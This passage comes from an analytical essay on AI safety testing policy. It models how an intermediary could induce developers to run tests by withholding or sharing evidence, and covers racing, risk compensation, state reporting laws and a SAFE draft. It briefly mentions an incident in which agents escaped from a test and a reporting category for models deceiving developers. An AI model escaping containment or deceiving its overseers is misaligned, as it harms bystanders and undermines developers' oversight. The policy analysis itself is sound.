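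Unlike the viewers, long-lived firms can use their own results again. Suppose a developer plans a second release with the same possible failures and tests for all 93 unsupported suspicions now. It loses 9.2 on the current model, but it then knows which 28 failures to look for in the next one. That knowledge is worth 28 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 15.1, so the developer gains 5.9 overall. If it were the only developer, it would run these tests without persuasion. If there are others, it has a reason to wait, because it would gain the full 15.1 if somebody else ran them.

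Delay hurts a developer more when it has competitors. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. In the pattern of behavior it studies, the firm that is behind always goes at full speed, while the leader sometimes pauses to let safety research catch up. If real firms behaved this way, a leader might accept a test that delayed its release, but a firm trying to catch up would refuse. The six developers would then need six different recommendation policies, which an intermediary can't provide if it sends them all the same message.

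More tests might also make developers feel able to go faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing AI companies and finds that they speed up their research when safety work becomes more effective, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that extra tests may help less than the number of repaired failures implies.

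### The harm from a diluted warning

When the intermediary has evidence of a danger, it always recommends the test to everybody at once. But it can't say that it has evidence, because developers would then know which recommendations have no evidence behind them. So a developer whose model has a proven failure learns only that the failure is 40 percent likely.

Suppose the test takes a month. Developers who knew the failure was real might switch off the affected feature the same day. If they thought it 40 percent likely, many would leave the feature running until they had the result. In seven of the 100 cases, this would expose users and bystanders for an extra month to a danger the intermediary knew about.

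In return, developers find and fix about 13 failures that nobody would have tested for under full disclosure. These failures still remain in place during the month of testing. If every failure does the same harm per month, the policy reduces total harm as long as the 13 would otherwise have lasted more than about a month and a half. Many undiscovered failures would probably last longer than that, so withholding the evidence probably does less harm than going without the tests.

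However, this count is too favorable to the policy. Failures for which there is already evidence are likely to be worse than average, since some will have been discovered because they caused trouble, and attackers may know about them. If they did five times as much harm per month as the other 13, those 13 would have to last almost four months to justify the delay. A single catastrophic failure among the seven could outweigh all the policy's gains.

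If an intermediary had known before the Hugging Face break-in that agents could escape from a test, a plain warning would also have helped companies outside the mechanism, like Hugging Face, to protect themselves, but a recommendation that AI developers run a test would not have reached them. In the models, nobody who receives a recommendation expects to lose by following it, but bystanders, who have neither agreed to the policy nor heard of it, have no such guarantee. The incident also shows that tests can injure outsiders, so inducing more of them is harmless only if developers contain them well.

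The intermediary could try to protect bystanders by including in every recommendation an instruction to switch the feature off until the developer has run the test. If this added 0.2 to the cost, developers would accept unwarranted recommendations in only 10 percent of cases. Full disclosure would then be the better policy, judged only by developers' payoffs.

The intermediary could instead disclose the most serious dangers immediately and withhold evidence only about the rest. If four of the seven were serious, it would have only three hidden findings to make its other recommendations credible, and could recommend 20 percent of the unsupported tests. A responsible intermediary should make at least this exception, but doing so removes more than half of the policy's effect. The exception also requires the intermediary to judge correctly which dangers are serious before anyone has tested for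 them.

Current American reporting laws would leave room for such secrecy. California, New York and Illinois share a definition of the incidents that developers must report. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They doubt that even the Hugging Face break-in clearly qualifies. Some of these laws also restrict what a state may share from companies' assessments of the models they use internally.

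Arnold and Llerena consider these gaps a defect. They want developers to report unexpected or alarming findings before anyone is hurt, and governments to warn companies that may be vulnerable. Under the SAFE draft, members would notify affected organizations as soon as possible, send a confidential report within four business days and, where appropriate, publish a preliminary report within 30 days. An intermediary that followed this timetable could withhold evidence from an incident for a few weeks at most. Developers that release a major model every few months could wait for the public report.

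### Warning everyone and rewarding those who test

A safer rule would be to disclose every danger immediately, with the evidence, and to keep only reassuring results secret. In the worked case, this would produce no extra tests. Developers would know that a recommendation sent without evidence of danger had no such evidence behind it, and at 30 percent they would refuse to follow it.

The rule can help when developers are willing to test at first but might stop too soon. Suppose they think a failure is 50 percent likely, and one developer's test would reveal a real failure half the time. If the others know this developer has tested and they hear no warning, they lower their estimate to 33 percent, which is too low to justify a test that costs 0.4. If they think it equally likely that nobody has tested yet, they lower it only to 43 percent and still test. The intermediary would therefore have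 to hide the number of tests as well as the results. Developers could work this out by sharing information, but the rule would not leave anyone exposed to a known danger.

The intermediary could also give results only to developers that run their share of the tests, as in the policy Cabrera sketched. Suppose six developers each plan a second release and divide the 93 unsupported suspicions among themselves. Each loses 1.5 on its share of the tests and gains 15.1 from knowing all the results, for a net gain of 13.6. A developer that stayed out and did all the testing itself would gain only 5.9, so it has good reason to join. The intermediary needs to send no unwarranted recommendations, and the group finds all 28 failures instead of 13.

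However, excluding a developer would expose its model's users to dangers that six other companies and the intermediary knew about. A benevolent intermediary would be tempted to warn the developer anyway, which would undo the incentive.

The intermediary could combine the two rules by warning everyone about a danger at once but giving only participants the full transcripts, ready-made tests and repairs. In the example, taking part is worthwhile if the extra material saves a participant just 0.06 on each failure it later has to find and fix. The benchmarks give airlines a similar incentive to submit their flight data.

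| Rule | What developers learn about a known danger | Extra tests in the worked case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted recommendations | That it is 40% likely | 46% of those without evidence | Delays action on known dangers |
| Dangers disclosed, reassuring results secret | Everything, at once | None | Helps only if developers are already willing to test |
| All results only for those who test | Everything, if they take part | All, if developers plan a second release | Leaves outsiders' users exposed |
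| Dangers disclosed, tools only for those who test | The danger and the evidence, at once | All, if the tools save enough | The intermediary must detect token tests |

The last rule withholds something useful, since an excluded developer will take longer to repair its model. But it doesn't rely on a random draw that nobody can check, and it still works if developers share information with each other.

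Making tests cheaper could achieve the same result without withholding information. The SAFE draft envisages publishing reusable tests, which would reduce the cost for everyone. In the worked case, developers under full disclosure think each unsupported suspicion has a 30 percent chance of being correct. If the cost of a test fell from 0.4 to just under 0.3, all the developers would run it for their own benefit.
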